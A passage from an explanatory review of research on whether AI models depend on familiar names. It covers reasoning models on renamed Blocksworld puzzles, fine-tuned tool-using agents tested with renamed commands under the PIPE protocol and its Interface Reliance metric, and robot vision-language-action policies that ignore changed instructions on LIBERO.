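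Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the same four-block puzzles in many vocabularies. It solved 5% when the four actions were called "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune", 14% with courtroom terms, and 48% with "whisper", "banish", "entangle" and "unmask". Related words seem to hurt performance because they suggest a different activity with its own natural order, which the model then has trouble setting aside. The pattern has exceptions. With cooking terms, QwQ solved 27%, close to the 29% it solved with invented words such as "flixate".

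QwQ scored 65% on the random-string version, its best result on any disguised version. Its written reasoning shows that it did well because it recognised Blocksworld and translated the strings straight back. It used about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that its training data contained a similar disguised version. Meaningless names are therefore a fair test only if the model has not learned to translate that kind of disguise.

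These results do not support a general ranking of renaming schemes by difficulty. In the o1-preview tests, random strings were harder than misleading words, but the random version also used a different prompt format. If a study uses only one set of replacement names, its results may reflect the peculiarities of those names as much as the model's general need for familiar ones.

### What happens inside the model

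Kharlapenko and colleagues also studied how QwQ processes unfamiliar names. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a vector. The researchers collected these vectors wherever an action's name appeared in QwQ's reasoning, then subtracted the average over all four actions to isolate what distinguishes one action from another.

"Attack" in one vocabulary and "illuminate" in another both stand for "pick up". As QwQ worked through the puzzles, its vectors for such pairs became more alike, while its vectors for different actions moved apart. The similarity between matching pairs levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. The vectors from ordinary Blocksworld moved towards the same pattern, so QwQ seems to build a representation of what each action does in the puzzle, whatever its name. The model QwQ was developed from showed much the same change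 when it read QwQ's reasoning. Training for reasoning may therefore matter mainly because it leads the model to write enough text to adapt in this way.

The vectors might change without affecting the answer, so the researchers intervened on them in three ways:

- They took vectors from late in successful attempts and mixed them into an early stage of other attempts. Vectors averaged across vocabularies raised the success rate by 1.4 percentage points at layer 40, and random vectors at layer 20 did not help.
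- They replaced the vectors for each name with the average for that action across vocabularies. QwQ did better with the matching averages than when the researchers shuffled them among the actions.
- They subtracted the vectors that QwQ had developed. This lowered its success rate by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones.

The comparisons with shuffled vectors are the most informative, because shuffling disturbs the model by a similar amount but breaks the link between a vector and its action. Together, the interventions support a modest causal role for the adapted vectors. The paper highlights a rise from 33% to over 40% in one vocabulary, but this was the best result among several layers. The average gains had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05 and would not remain significant after a strict correction for the number of conditions tested. In an exploratory run, adding even shuffled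 vectors at later layers improved results, which the proposed mechanism does not readily explain.

Random vectors also helped, but only at early layers. Kharlapenko and colleagues think the noise blurred the words' usual meanings. If so, QwQ had difficulty partly because words like "attack" kept their usual meanings.

### Dependence or decoding cost

A model that solves fewer problems after renaming may have relied on the original names. Or it may be able to plan but lose time and make mistakes because it has to keep looking up what each new name means. A person could solve Mystery Blocksworld with a handwritten glossary but would be slower than with ordinary blocks, and that wouldn't mean the person can't plan.

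The explanations differ in what extra effort should achieve. Add a token budget B to the earlier notation, so that S(i, E, B) is the success rate when the model may write up to B tokens. If renaming only adds a decoding cost of c tokens, then

S(i′, E′, B + c) ≈ S(i, E, B).

The model should catch up once it has enough room. If it depends on the names, a gap should remain however large the budget.

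GPT-4 seems to depend on familiar wording. Valmeekam and colleagues gave it a glossary that translated every term of Mystery Blocksworld back into blocks and hands, but it solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about 35% in ordinary words. With the glossary, GPT-4 didn't have to discover what the terms meant, but it still had to apply the translations throughout and convert its answer back. That extra work seems too simple to account for most of the gap.

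In reasoning models, the effort of decoding the new names explains more of the loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more on the renamed puzzles and did nearly as well on them as on the ordinary ones. QwQ averaged about 3,600 tokens on ordinary Blocksworld and 16,200 on the original Mystery version, and it spent roughly the first half of its reasoning comparing the start with the goal and exploring what the actions do. It solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of the Mystery ones. But the researchers cut off each attempt at 24,576 tokens, so some of its failures may have come from reaching that limit.

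To separate decoding from planning, Obadinma and Zhu first asked each model to guess the ordinary meaning of every name, then rewrote the problem with those guesses and asked for a plan. On Blocksworld, R1's success rose from 33% to 55% and o4-mini's from 40% to 64%, reversing between two fifths and half of the drop caused by renaming. The models had guessed only about half of the meanings correctly. On a simple navigation task, o4-mini guessed 82% of the meanings correctly and its success rose from 60% to 98%. The models could evidently work out much of the vocabulary but did not make full use of it while planning. However, the result cannot be used to choose between the explanations, because the translation both reduced the decoding work and gave the models familiar words to plan with.

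Two other findings are hard to explain by the effort of decoding names alone. QwQ had just as many names to decode in the gardening vocabulary as in the one with "whisper" and "banish", yet it solved 5% of the puzzles in one and 48% in the other. The words' usual meanings must have influenced it, so it depended on names to some extent. Extra decoding should also have made R1 write more, but when the navigation task used optimised names, its output became about a quarter shorter and its success rate fell from 97% to 29%. It also corrected itself less, using words such as "wait" an average of 19 times per attempt instead of 61.

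Longer reasoning is ambiguous evidence that a model is decoding the new names. Each random string takes several tokens, so copying them lengthens the text even if the model understands them at once. A model may also write more because it is confused. On Blocksworld, R1's output more than doubled in length under the optimised names, while its success fell by more than half. Rising token counts are better evidence of decoding when success recovers too, as it largely did for Gemini.

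In the game study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap between original names and placeholders grew from 9 percentage points after one move to 18 after ten. Decoding the names once at the start would not explain this growth, because the effort would not increase as the game went on. The gap could grow because the model has a small chance of confusing two names at every step, or because it relies on familiar words to keep track of the game. None of these studies gradually raised the token budget to test whether the success rate on renamed problems eventually matches the rate on ordinary ones.

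## Tool-using agents whose commands were renamed

Researchers who test planning can usually only guess which names appeared in a model's training data. With tool-using agents, they can control this by fine-tuning a model on recordings that use one set of command names and then testing it with another. Gu and colleagues ran such tests in 16 environments and included models without the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned agents often did much worse when the commands were renamed, and some kept using the old names after the environment had rejected them.

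Two of the environments are widely used in research on agents. ALFWorld is a simulated house that the agent explores through text. The agent receives a chore, such as putting a pan on the dining table, and types commands like "go to desk 1". WebShop is a simulated online shop with two commands, "search" and "click". The agent reads what a customer wants, looks through the products and picks one, and is scored on how good the choice was.

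### The PIPE protocol

Gu and colleagues call their test PIPE, short for Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation. The interface is the list of commands an agent may use, with each command's name, a description of what it does and the format for typing it. PIPE changes the names in four steps:

1. The researchers choose two sets of new names. One set consists of synonyms, so "go to" becomes "navigate to" and "click" becomes "press". The other consists of symbols: "z1", "z2" and so on. Several reviewers checked that each synonym expressed the same action and made the task neither easier nor harder.
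2. A program between the agent and the environment puts the new names into the agent's instructions and into the environment's later messages.
3. When the agent types a new name, the program translates it back and passes the command to the environment, which works exactly as before.
4. When the agent types an old name, the program refuses the command and returns an error.

Without the refusals, an agent could ignore the new names and still succeed. PIPE changes only the agent's own commands, while other researchers have reworded ALFWorld's chores or renamed parts of the code that coding agents work on.

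The program sometimes changed the descriptions too. In TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft, it also replaced command names inside ordinary sentences. When symbols replaced the names, the instructions read "You can z1 an object (ingredients) from the z2 or the environment", and the agent had to guess that "z1" means "get". This seems to have done little harm. Six of the seven models without fine-tuning lost at most 7 points, though Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the open models, fell from 42 to 24.

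### Agents with and without fine-tuning

The environments come from two public collections, six from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym. ALFWorld and WebShop are in both. The others include databases, a Linux command line, a simulated science laboratory, a weather service and Wordle.

For AgentBench, Gu and colleagues tested models that other researchers had already fine-tuned on recordings from the same environments. The AgentLM models are versions of Llama 2, an open language model from 2023. These are the WebShop scores:

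| Model | Fine-tuned on recordings | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 46 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |
| AgentLM-7b | Yes | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | Yes | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM-70b | Yes | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | Yes | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |

With the original names, AgentLM-14b had the best score in the table. With either set of new names, all three AgentLM models lost more than 90% of their score, while GPT-3.5 improved slightly. Larger AgentLM models were not more robust, and on AgentBench's database tasks the largest one fell from 42 to 2 when the commands were replaced with synonyms, while the two smaller ones held steady or improved.

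This comparison has a weakness, because the models differ in much more than their fine-tuning. It includes no plain Llama 2, which might also have failed with new names. The AgentGym half is cleaner. There Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models themselves and tested each one before and after. These are the results on ALFWorld, as percentages of tasks completed:

| Model | Fine-tuned | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
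|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 7.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Yes | 30.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 22.5 | 25 | 27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 46 | 31.5 | 13 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 46 | 47 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | No | 50.5 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen3 14B | Yes | 55 | 44 | 36 |

Fine-tuning helped all four models when the commands kept their original names, so a developer who tested only the original interface would have seen an improvement. When symbols replaced the names, all four did worse than they had before fine-tuning. For Qwen3 8B, fine-tuning raised the score by 5 points with the original names but lowered it by 10.5 points with synonyms and 14.5 with symbols.

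Fine-tuning lowered all four models' scores in Wordle and a maze game, even with the original names. It raised all four models' scores in two other environments, and at least part of the gain remained after the renaming. In SciWorld, the simulated laboratory, fine-tuning added between 26 and 46 points with the original names, and each model kept between 30% and 46% of its gain when averaged over the two renamed versions. On AgentGym's WebShop, fine-tuning raised Qwen3 8B's score from 10.8 to 86.4, and the model still scored 80.4 with synonyms and 84.7 with symbols.

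When PIPE renamed both WebShop commands, the AgentLM models failed, but Qwen3 8B was hardly affected. Qwen3 is a newer model, and AgentGym supplies 3,930 WebShop recordings, compared with 351 in the AgentLM training data. Either difference could explain the result. Trajectory fine-tuning can evidently make a model depend strongly on command names, but it does not always do so.

### Repeating a refused command

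Gu and colleagues show two failures in detail. In WebShop, a fine-tuned agent was looking for a men's dress shirt, and its instructions listed "find" and "press" as the only valid commands. It typed "click[delft]" and was told that "click" was invalid and that it should use "press" instead. It then typed "click[xx-large]" and got the same reply. In ALFWorld, an agent had to inspect a CD with a desk lamp. It typed "go to desk 1", was told to use "navigate to", and then typed "go to drawer 1".

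The researchers counted calls that used the old command names across AgentGym. In SciWorld, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B used old names an average of 13.2 times per task when the new names were synonyms and 14.3 times when they were symbols. Before fine-tuning, the averages were 0.15 and 0.01. Qwen3 8B almost never used old names before fine-tuning, but afterward it used them 3.7 times per task with synonyms and 6.7 times with symbols.

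The error messages in the two printed cases named the correct replacement, so the agents only had to copy it. The difficulty of decoding new names, which explained part of the loss in planning, is therefore an unlikely cause of these failures. Training had made the old command too strong a habit.

Agents that fail when their commands are renamed may still have learned what the commands do. An agent that clicks on "xx-large" while shopping for a shirt has chosen a sensible action but used the wrong word for it. In that case, the memorised word is keeping it from using what it has learned.

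Some of these habits don't come from trajectory fine-tuning. In the AgentGym database environment, the agent must begin its query with a marker. PIPE replaced the usual marker for SQL, the standard database language, with a new one. Several models without the fine-tuning kept writing the usual marker, presumably because they had seen it often in ordinary training text. Gemma 3 4B, for example, wrote it 6.9 times per task when the new marker was a synonym.

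### Interface Reliance

A lower score after renaming shows that an agent has trouble with the new names but does not measure its preference for the old ones. To measure this, Gu and colleagues offer both names at once. The prompt states that, say, "get_relations" and "list_relations" do the same thing, and the agent may use either. For K tasks, let oₖ be the number of calls with original names in task k and sₖ the number with synonyms. Interface Reliance is

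IR = exp[ (1/K) Σₖ log( (oₖ + α) / (sₖ + α) ) ],

where α is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means no overall preference, and higher values mean a preference for the original names.

Suppose an agent makes 9 calls with original names and 1 with a synonym in one task, and 3 of each in another. With α = 1, the ratios are (9 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 5 and (3 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 1. Interface Reliance is their geometric mean, √(5 × 1), or about 2.24.

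An ordinary average would give 3, and with longer tasks it can mislead badly. Agents tend to stick with the first name they use, so a long task can produce an enormous ratio. In BabyAI, a navigation game, GPT-3.5 had many tasks with a single call by synonym and many others with 20 calls by original name. Those tasks have ratios of 0.5 and 21 respectively. The ordinary average of the two ratios is 10.75, which suggests an overwhelming preference, while their geometric mean is 3.24. Long tasks still influence the geometric mean more than short ones do, but much less than they influence the ordinary average.

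A model may also favour whichever name the prompt lists first. The researchers therefore run all the tasks twice, once with the original names first and once with the synonyms first, and combine the results. If an agent always picks the first name, its choices in the two runs cancel out and its score is 1.

In SciWorld, the four fine-tuned models scored between 2.65 and 7.69, while the models without fine-tuning scored between 0.22 and 1.08. In Wordle and the maze game, nearly all scores were close to 1. The highest score, 15.50, came from the mid-sized AgentLM on AgentBench's version of ALFWorld. In that version, PIPE renames only the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", which the agent writes before its reasoning and its command. Commands such as "go to" keep their names. The score therefore reflects reliance on a format and doesn't measure whether the agent relies on the names of household actions.

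If an agent never uses the synonym, its ratio is (o + α)/α, which depends on the length of the task and the choice of α. A ratio of about 15 therefore does not mean that the agent used the old labels 15 times as often as the new ones. The same AgentLM scored 29.81 with α = 0.5 and 8.34 with α = 2, and all three values fit an agent that wrote the old labels 14 or 15 times per task and never wrote the new ones. Scores this high are best read as showing that the agent almost always used the old name, and comparing their exact sizes across environments means little.

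A model can also score above 1 without trajectory fine-tuning. On the Linux command line, GPT-3.5 scored 2.72 without it, while the mid-sized AgentLM scored 1.38 with it. One of the original names there was "bash", which any model trained on text about Linux will have seen.

Gu and colleagues also tracked Qwen3 8B over eight epochs (passes through the training data). On the AgentBench database tasks, its score with the original names rose early on, while its scores with new names fell and its Interface Reliance increased. Later, the scores with new names recovered and its Interface Reliance dropped slightly. The recovery was weaker on the Linux command line. In SciWorld, the gap between scores with the original and new names lasted through all eight epochs for both Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. A developer who stops training when the score with the original names looks good may therefore pick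 a version that is unusually dependent on those names, but training longer does not reliably fix the problem.

### Two results that need another explanation

The mid-sized AgentLM's success on WebShop fell sharply when it had to use new command names, even though its Interface Reliance of 1.00 suggests it had no preference for the old ones. The paper labels this model 14b in some tables and 13b in others.

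One possible reason is that when the prompt lists "search" and "query" as equivalent, the agent can work out the unfamiliar name from the familiar one. It may then use "query" correctly in that test but fail in the other, where "search" is removed.

The formula itself could also produce a score near 1. An agent that makes no recognisable calls has a ratio of (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1, the same as an agent that uses both names equally. Fine-tuned agents do sometimes fail this completely. On a renamed database task, one that had to find how many medals the United States had won answered with the column heading "Total", then invented further questions from the user and answered those too. The success rate with both names available would help to decide between these explanations. On its own, a score near 1 does not show that an agent can cope with new names.

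GPT-5-mini, which had none of this fine-tuning, is the other difficulty. On AgentBench's WebShop, synonyms barely affected its score, but with symbols it fell from 36.2 to 1.25. The task was still possible with symbols, since GPT-3.5 scored 50.5 with them. GPT-5-mini also doesn't seem to fall back on the old names. On AgentGym's WebShop, it made no calls with them, yet its score dropped from 21.9 to about 7 with both sets of new names.

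Something else about the changed interface must have disrupted the agent, perhaps the format of its replies or the way it read the instructions. A drop in performance after renaming is therefore weak evidence about the cause on its own. AgentGym provides stronger evidence that trajectory fine-tuning makes models depend on names, because the same models kept using old names after the training but had rarely done so before it.

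### Milder renaming, and what descriptions contribute

A study of satellite-image agents seems to contradict these results. In *EO-GYM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 7,642 recordings of agents using 35 tools to find and analyse images, then renamed every tool. The model answered 65% of questions correctly on one attempt with the old names and 66% with the new ones, and its calls failed no more often. They conclude that the model had learned what the tools do, since one that had memorised the names should have done worse.

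Their renaming was much milder than PIPE's, however, because it changed only the first word of each name. For example, "get_object_bbox_by_sar_image" became "access_object_bbox_by_sar_image". A model that had memorised the rest of the name would have had little trouble. The result shows that the agent did not depend on the first word, but not how it would have handled a name like "z1".

Ma and colleagues also ran a harder test, with tools the agent had never seen. They fine-tuned a model on recordings of tool calls that fetched ordinary photographs from different dates, then tested it on tasks that required a separate set of tools for multispectral images, which record additional wavelengths of light. The success rate on one attempt rose from 5.7% to 10.9% after fine-tuning. Both scores are low, but memorised tool names could not have produced the gain.

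PIPE keeps the descriptions and changes the names, so it cannot show how much the descriptions help. *Show-Harness* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) varied both. Its system lets a model that reads images and text control a robot arm by choosing small steps. In the experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no fine-tuning for the task, had to put a block or a banana on a plate. The six movement commands had either meaningful names or arbitrary symbols, with or without written conventions explaining their physical effects. Each of the four combinations got 20 trials.

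With the conventions, symbols worked nearly as well as meaningful names. With names alone, the model could still use the robot, but less efficiently. It succeeded in only 1 of 20 trials with symbols alone, where it had to work out what each symbol did by trying it and comparing the camera images before and after. Only 23.3% of its guesses about the symbols were right, compared with about 17% expected from matching six symbols to six movements at random.

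The model failed when the symbols were unexplained, so it must have succeeded with explained symbols by reading the explanations, not by working out the commands through trial and error. Twenty trials with one model are not many, but the difference is large. A capable model that has not practised with particular command names can apparently do without them if something tells it what each command does.

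Another study also found that tool names mattered little before training. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability a small Qwen model gave to each token in commands that stored information in different ways. On average, the model gave higher probabilities to ordinary file operations than to special-purpose memory tools. Giving the file tool a name the model had never seen changed the average log-probability by at most 0.013 nats per token, or about 1% in a token's probability. The model therefore favoured file operations whatever the tool was called. The study measured probabilities, not success rates, but its results fit PIPE's finding that most models cope well with new names until developers fine-tune them on old ones.

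### Training that reduces the dependence

Gu and colleagues suggest that a model depends more on command names when it has to learn many commands from few examples. Renaming caused large drops in performance in SciWorld, which has 26 commands, and ALFWorld, which has 13. It barely hurt the performance of fine-tuned agents in the AgentGym database environment, which has one command format and 3,000 recordings. The researchers therefore recommend providing more examples per tool or introducing tools a few at a time.

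Their own data fit this explanation only loosely. The weather service has 19 commands and only 311 recordings, yet fine-tuned agents almost never used its old names. In AgentBench, the AgentLM models lost 49 to 57 points on WebShop, which has two commands, but only 5 to 9 on a knowledge-graph environment that has seven commands and a similar number of recordings. The number of commands may matter, but it cannot be the main factor in these cases.

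Agent-FLAN's developers tried to teach a model the skill without tying it to one format. When commands were renamed, its scores held up better than AgentLM's in some environments. On WebShop, however, it kept only about 30% of its score when synonyms replaced the original names, and none when symbols did. In ALFWorld it scored 0 with the original names, so its score could not fall. Gu and colleagues describe its advantage as a correlation because they did not test which part of the training was responsible.

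Changing the names during training is a more direct approach. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning on recordings with reinforcement learning, using the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tasks about places and simple calculations. It tests three changes to the tools. The first alters the names slightly, by adding a meaningless ending or using a synonym. The second replaces them with random identifiers such as "Tool_2A3D". The third keeps a familiar name but changes the tool's description to forbid using it.

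The forbidden tool works like Pfungst's false signals because its name and description conflict. Lv and colleagues also penalise agents that repeat an invalid call. An agent that makes n such attempts scores e^−(n−1), so one attempt scores 1, two score 0.37 and three score 0.14.

The researchers found that the model fine-tuned on recordings was prone to "symbolic anchoring", their term for a rigid dependence on memorised tool names. The agent trained with reinforcement learning paid more attention to what the tools do, but was worse at recognising tasks that could not be solved. The difference makes sense, because fine-tuning on recordings rewards the model for reproducing each word, including the command's name, while the reinforcement learning in this study rewarded correct answers and a valid format. But if the names never change during reinforcement learning, the agent can still earn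 its reward by relying on them.

Lv and colleagues propose adding noise to the names in the training recordings and including unusual replies from the environment. If a tool's name varies from one recording to the next, its description is the only dependable guide to what it does. They report that training this way reduces the losses under changed conditions. The test changes did not appear in training, so the model could not have memorised them.

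*AgentRobustBench* (2026) borrows the same idea from robotics, where developers vary textures, friction and sensor noise in simulation so that real conditions are less likely to be unfamiliar. For tool-using agents, it adds garbled text, irrelevant tools, misleading descriptions and temporary errors to the training recordings. These changes target more than dependence on names. Variety in training may be necessary even for agents that learn partly through reinforcement learning. *AdaReasoner* (2026) trains agents to solve visual problems. It tested them on tools that worked as before but had entirely new definitions, and reports that its basic training recipe was not enough for reliable performance with unfamiliar tools.

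Better training would not remove every source of old names. Many agents now save notes and records of past tasks, which can preserve an outdated interface just as fine-tuning can. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on services that had changed one detail, such as a field name, without announcing it. Agents with experience of the earlier version failed most of the tasks, while agents without it mostly succeeded. Some real services make the problem worse by accepting requests in the old form and ignoring fields they do not recognise, so agents do not get the kind of error message that PIPE's agents received.

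## Robots given a different instruction in the same scene

The fine-tuned agents in the last section relied too much on particular words. Many robots instead perform the same task whatever the instruction says, so rewording the instruction cannot reveal this fault. Researchers therefore keep the scene the same and ask for a different task.

### Robot policies and the LIBERO benchmark

A vision-language-action policy is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images, a written instruction and the arm's current position, and produces a short series of movements. For a single arm, each movement is usually seven numbers: three to shift the gripper, three to turn it and one to open or close it. Developers typically start with a model that already relates images to text and train it to imitate recorded demonstrations.

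Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which one robot arm handles household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks, and a policy usually attempts each task 50 times. Policies are tested on the same tasks they were trained on. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the instruction, objects and goal stay the same, and that the objects' starting positions shift too little for a person to notice.

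The suites differ in how much a robot needs the instruction:

- In LIBERO-Goal, one scene serves all ten tasks, which include turning on the stove and putting a bowl on it. Only the instruction identifies the task.
- In LIBERO-Object, the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket. Each item comes with its own arrangement of other objects, so the layout gives the answer away.
- In LIBERO-Spatial, the goal is always the same and only the starting arrangement differs. The instruction adds nothing.
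- LIBERO-Long contains longer tasks with several stages.

Xie and Alanwar adopt an explanation from Lian and colleagues for why this matters in training. Let a be the demonstrated action, i the instruction and E the scene. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the scene is known, has an upper limit:

I(a; i | E) ≤ H(i | E),

where H(i | E) is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. With ten equally common instructions in one scene, as in LIBERO-Goal, the limit is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the scene determines the instruction, the limit is zero. A policy that never reads the instruction can then imitate the demonstrations as well as one that does.

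### From "robust to rewording" to "ignores the words"

Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx". The arm made nearly the same movement and still reached for the salad dressing. When they kept the instruction but removed the bottle, the arm closed on nothing where the bottle usually stood. These are individual examples, not success rates, but they suggest that the robot was replaying a memorised movement.

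Fei and colleagues came to suspect the same thing from a result that at first looked encouraging. They tested ten policies under seven kinds of change, including new camera angles, starting positions and lighting. To test language, they had a language model rewrite the instructions, sometimes drastically. For example, a plate became "the flat surface used for holding food". Rewording lowered success by an average of 25.3 percentage points, the second-smallest loss of the seven. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open policy OpenVLA, fell only from 97.1% to 81.5% with reworded instructions, but to 37.2% when the arm started in a different position.

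Two possible explanations were that OpenVLA-OFT understood language well or that it picked out a few key words. Fei and colleagues considered the second unlikely because some rewritten instructions had replaced those words with little harm to performance. A third was that the model worked from the images and hardly used the instruction.

OpenVLA-OFT had coped with reworded instructions because it was not using the words. It did almost as well on LIBERO-Object without any instruction, and when Fei and colleagues named a different object from the same scene, success fell nearly to zero. In one case the instruction asked for the butter, and the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in the original task.

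The study's broader conclusion, that models tend to ignore instructions completely, goes too far. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 26.8% when the instructions were reworded, so the wording clearly affected it. The swapped-object test covered only LIBERO-Object, where policies need the instruction least. Even OpenVLA-OFT succeeded much less often on the long tasks when the instruction was blank, and Xie and Alanwar summarise the same study as finding a large drop on LIBERO-Goal too.

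### Shuffled and masked words

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* includes a masking test that replaces words in the instructions with a mask symbol at four different rates. The table shows success on LIBERO for π0 and its successor π0.5, two widely used policies from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Instruction | π0 (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.2 | 95.2 |
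| Words in random order | 89.4 | 95.2 |
| Masked, lowest rate | 72.7 | 92.7 |
| Masked, second rate | 42.5 | 82.7 |
| Masked, third rate | 22.2 | 69.6 |
| Masked, highest rate | 7.8 | 55.5 |
| Blank | 25.2 | 50.1 |
| "Do something" | 26.3 | 46.9 |

Changing the word order hardly affected performance, which could mean that the policies ignored the instruction or that they relied on key words. Masking words lowered performance, which shows that both policies used some of them. π0.5 still completed half the tasks with no instruction, so the scene alone must have been enough for many of them. π0 did worse with heavy masking than with a blank instruction. The mask symbols themselves must therefore have disrupted it, so its low scores under masking are not due only to the missing meaning.

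A separate test used only LIBERO-Goal, where the robot needs the instruction to identify the task. With minor word changes, such as "move" for "put", π0.5 succeeded 95.0% of the time. When descriptions replaced the objects' names, so that a wine bottle became a sealed container for "grape-based drinks", π0.5 succeeded 30.4% of the time and π0 only 7.4%. Fei and colleagues had found that similar rewrites did little harm, but they averaged over suites in which the instruction was mostly redundant. The same policy can therefore neglect the instruction in one suite and depend on its exact wording in another.

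### Asking for another object on the table

*Encoded but Not in Control* examines the swapped-object failure in the most detail. It covers two vision-language-action policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the camera image will change. In each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes containing six objects, the researchers asked for each of the five objects that the original instruction had not named. For example, "Pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" might become "Pick up the milk and place it in the basket." The robot could see and reach every object and had handled each of them in training. The team repeated the test with π0.5 and GR00T on real robots in six scenes.

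The table distinguishes attempts in which the robot clearly went for an object from those in which it also finished the task.

| Setting | Policy | Went for requested object (%) | Completed requested task (%) | Went for original object (%) | Completed original task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
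| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

In simulation, the robots went for an object nobody had asked for in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts. They usually picked it up and delivered it competently, so clumsiness cannot explain the failure.

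By the inequality in the first section, a policy that ignores its instruction can have success rates on the original and swapped tasks that total at most 100%. FastWAM succeeded 100% of the time on the original tasks and 0% on the swapped ones, which is consistent with ignoring the instruction completely. π0.5 succeeded 98.2% and 11.5% of the time, for a total of 109.7%, so it was using the instruction to some extent.

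Changing the instruction also affected the old behaviour, which would not happen if the robots ignored instructions completely. LingBot-VA completed the original task 99.6% of the time with the original instruction but 84.4% with a different one. For π0.5, the rate fell from 98.2% to 69.5%. The new instruction disrupted the robots' movements much more often than it redirected them.

The researchers also replaced the nouns in the instruction with random ones, or the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as one about finding a rusty lamp and bringing it to a volcano. They tested these changes on LIBERO and on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for a two-armed robot. They counted a trial as a success if the robot completed the original task. Each cell gives the percentage of successes with the original instruction, random nouns and a random sentence, in that order.

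| Tasks | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.8 / 99.0 / 66.4 | 97.7 / 96.6 / 53.2 | 98.2 / 73.6 / 37.4 | 98.5 / 90.4 / 75.2 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.2 / 96.6 / 64.9 | 98.5 / 94.4 / 52.8 | 100 / 92.6 / 87.0 | 99.6 / 83.4 / 49.2 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.0 / 81.5 / 11.7 | 97.5 / 75.2 / 4.0 | 97.0 / 49.0 / 4.8 | 97.2 / 61.4 / 12.0 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4 / 94.2 / 78.6 | 94.4 / 87.4 / 59.6 | 95.2 / 82.2 / 47.6 | 98.5 / 89.6 / 79.8 |
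| RoboTwin, standard scenes | 72.8 / 60.3 / 48.9 | 69.5 / 58.2 / 48.4 | 91.9 / 81.6 / 51.0 | 92.9 / 82.6 / 59.6 |
| RoboTwin, varied scenes | 71.3 / 56.1 / 47.0 | 67.4 / 48.9 / 42.1 | 91.8 / 76.6 / 38.8 | 91.6 / 76.4 / 48.6 |

Robots given random sentences as instructions almost never succeeded on LIBERO-Goal, where a robot cannot tell the task from the scene. In other tests, they still completed a large share of the tasks, even though the sentences didn't mention them.

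The small effect of random nouns is harder to interpret. On LIBERO, the researchers replaced only words from a list of 45, which includes "basket", "plate" and "butter" but not "stove", "ketchup" or "milk". An instruction to fetch the ketchup therefore still named the ketchup. The robots may have seemed resilient to random nouns partly because they could still use the names that remained.

### The new target is encoded but does not control the arm

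A policy could fail to follow a new instruction because the name of the new object gets lost inside the network. To check this, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's internal vectors. If a probe can identify the requested object, the vectors still contain that information in an accessible form.

For each combination of scene and requested object, the researchers averaged the vectors at the positions of the instruction's words in π0.5 and GR00T, before and after fine-tuning. Probes on these averages identified the requested object almost perfectly in every case, and also identified the scene. The vectors therefore still encoded the new object, even though the robot reached for the old one.

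This result is less surprising than it sounds, because one of the words at those positions is the object's name. It rules out the explanation that the policy had lost the name, but it does not show that the policy had connected the name to the right bottle on the table or used the name in choosing a movement.

The researchers estimated how much each input contributed to the robot's movements by measuring attention, the mechanism by which one part of the network draws on another. Each input token passes a vector to the part that produces the action. The researchers added up these vectors across all layers and compared their lengths. For π0.5, the instruction accounted for 25.6 to 27.9% of the total on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin and 9.7% on the real robot. For GR00T, it accounted for 18.5 to 23.4% on LIBERO, about 12% on RoboTwin and 13.5% on the real robot. Images or the robot's state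 accounted for more.

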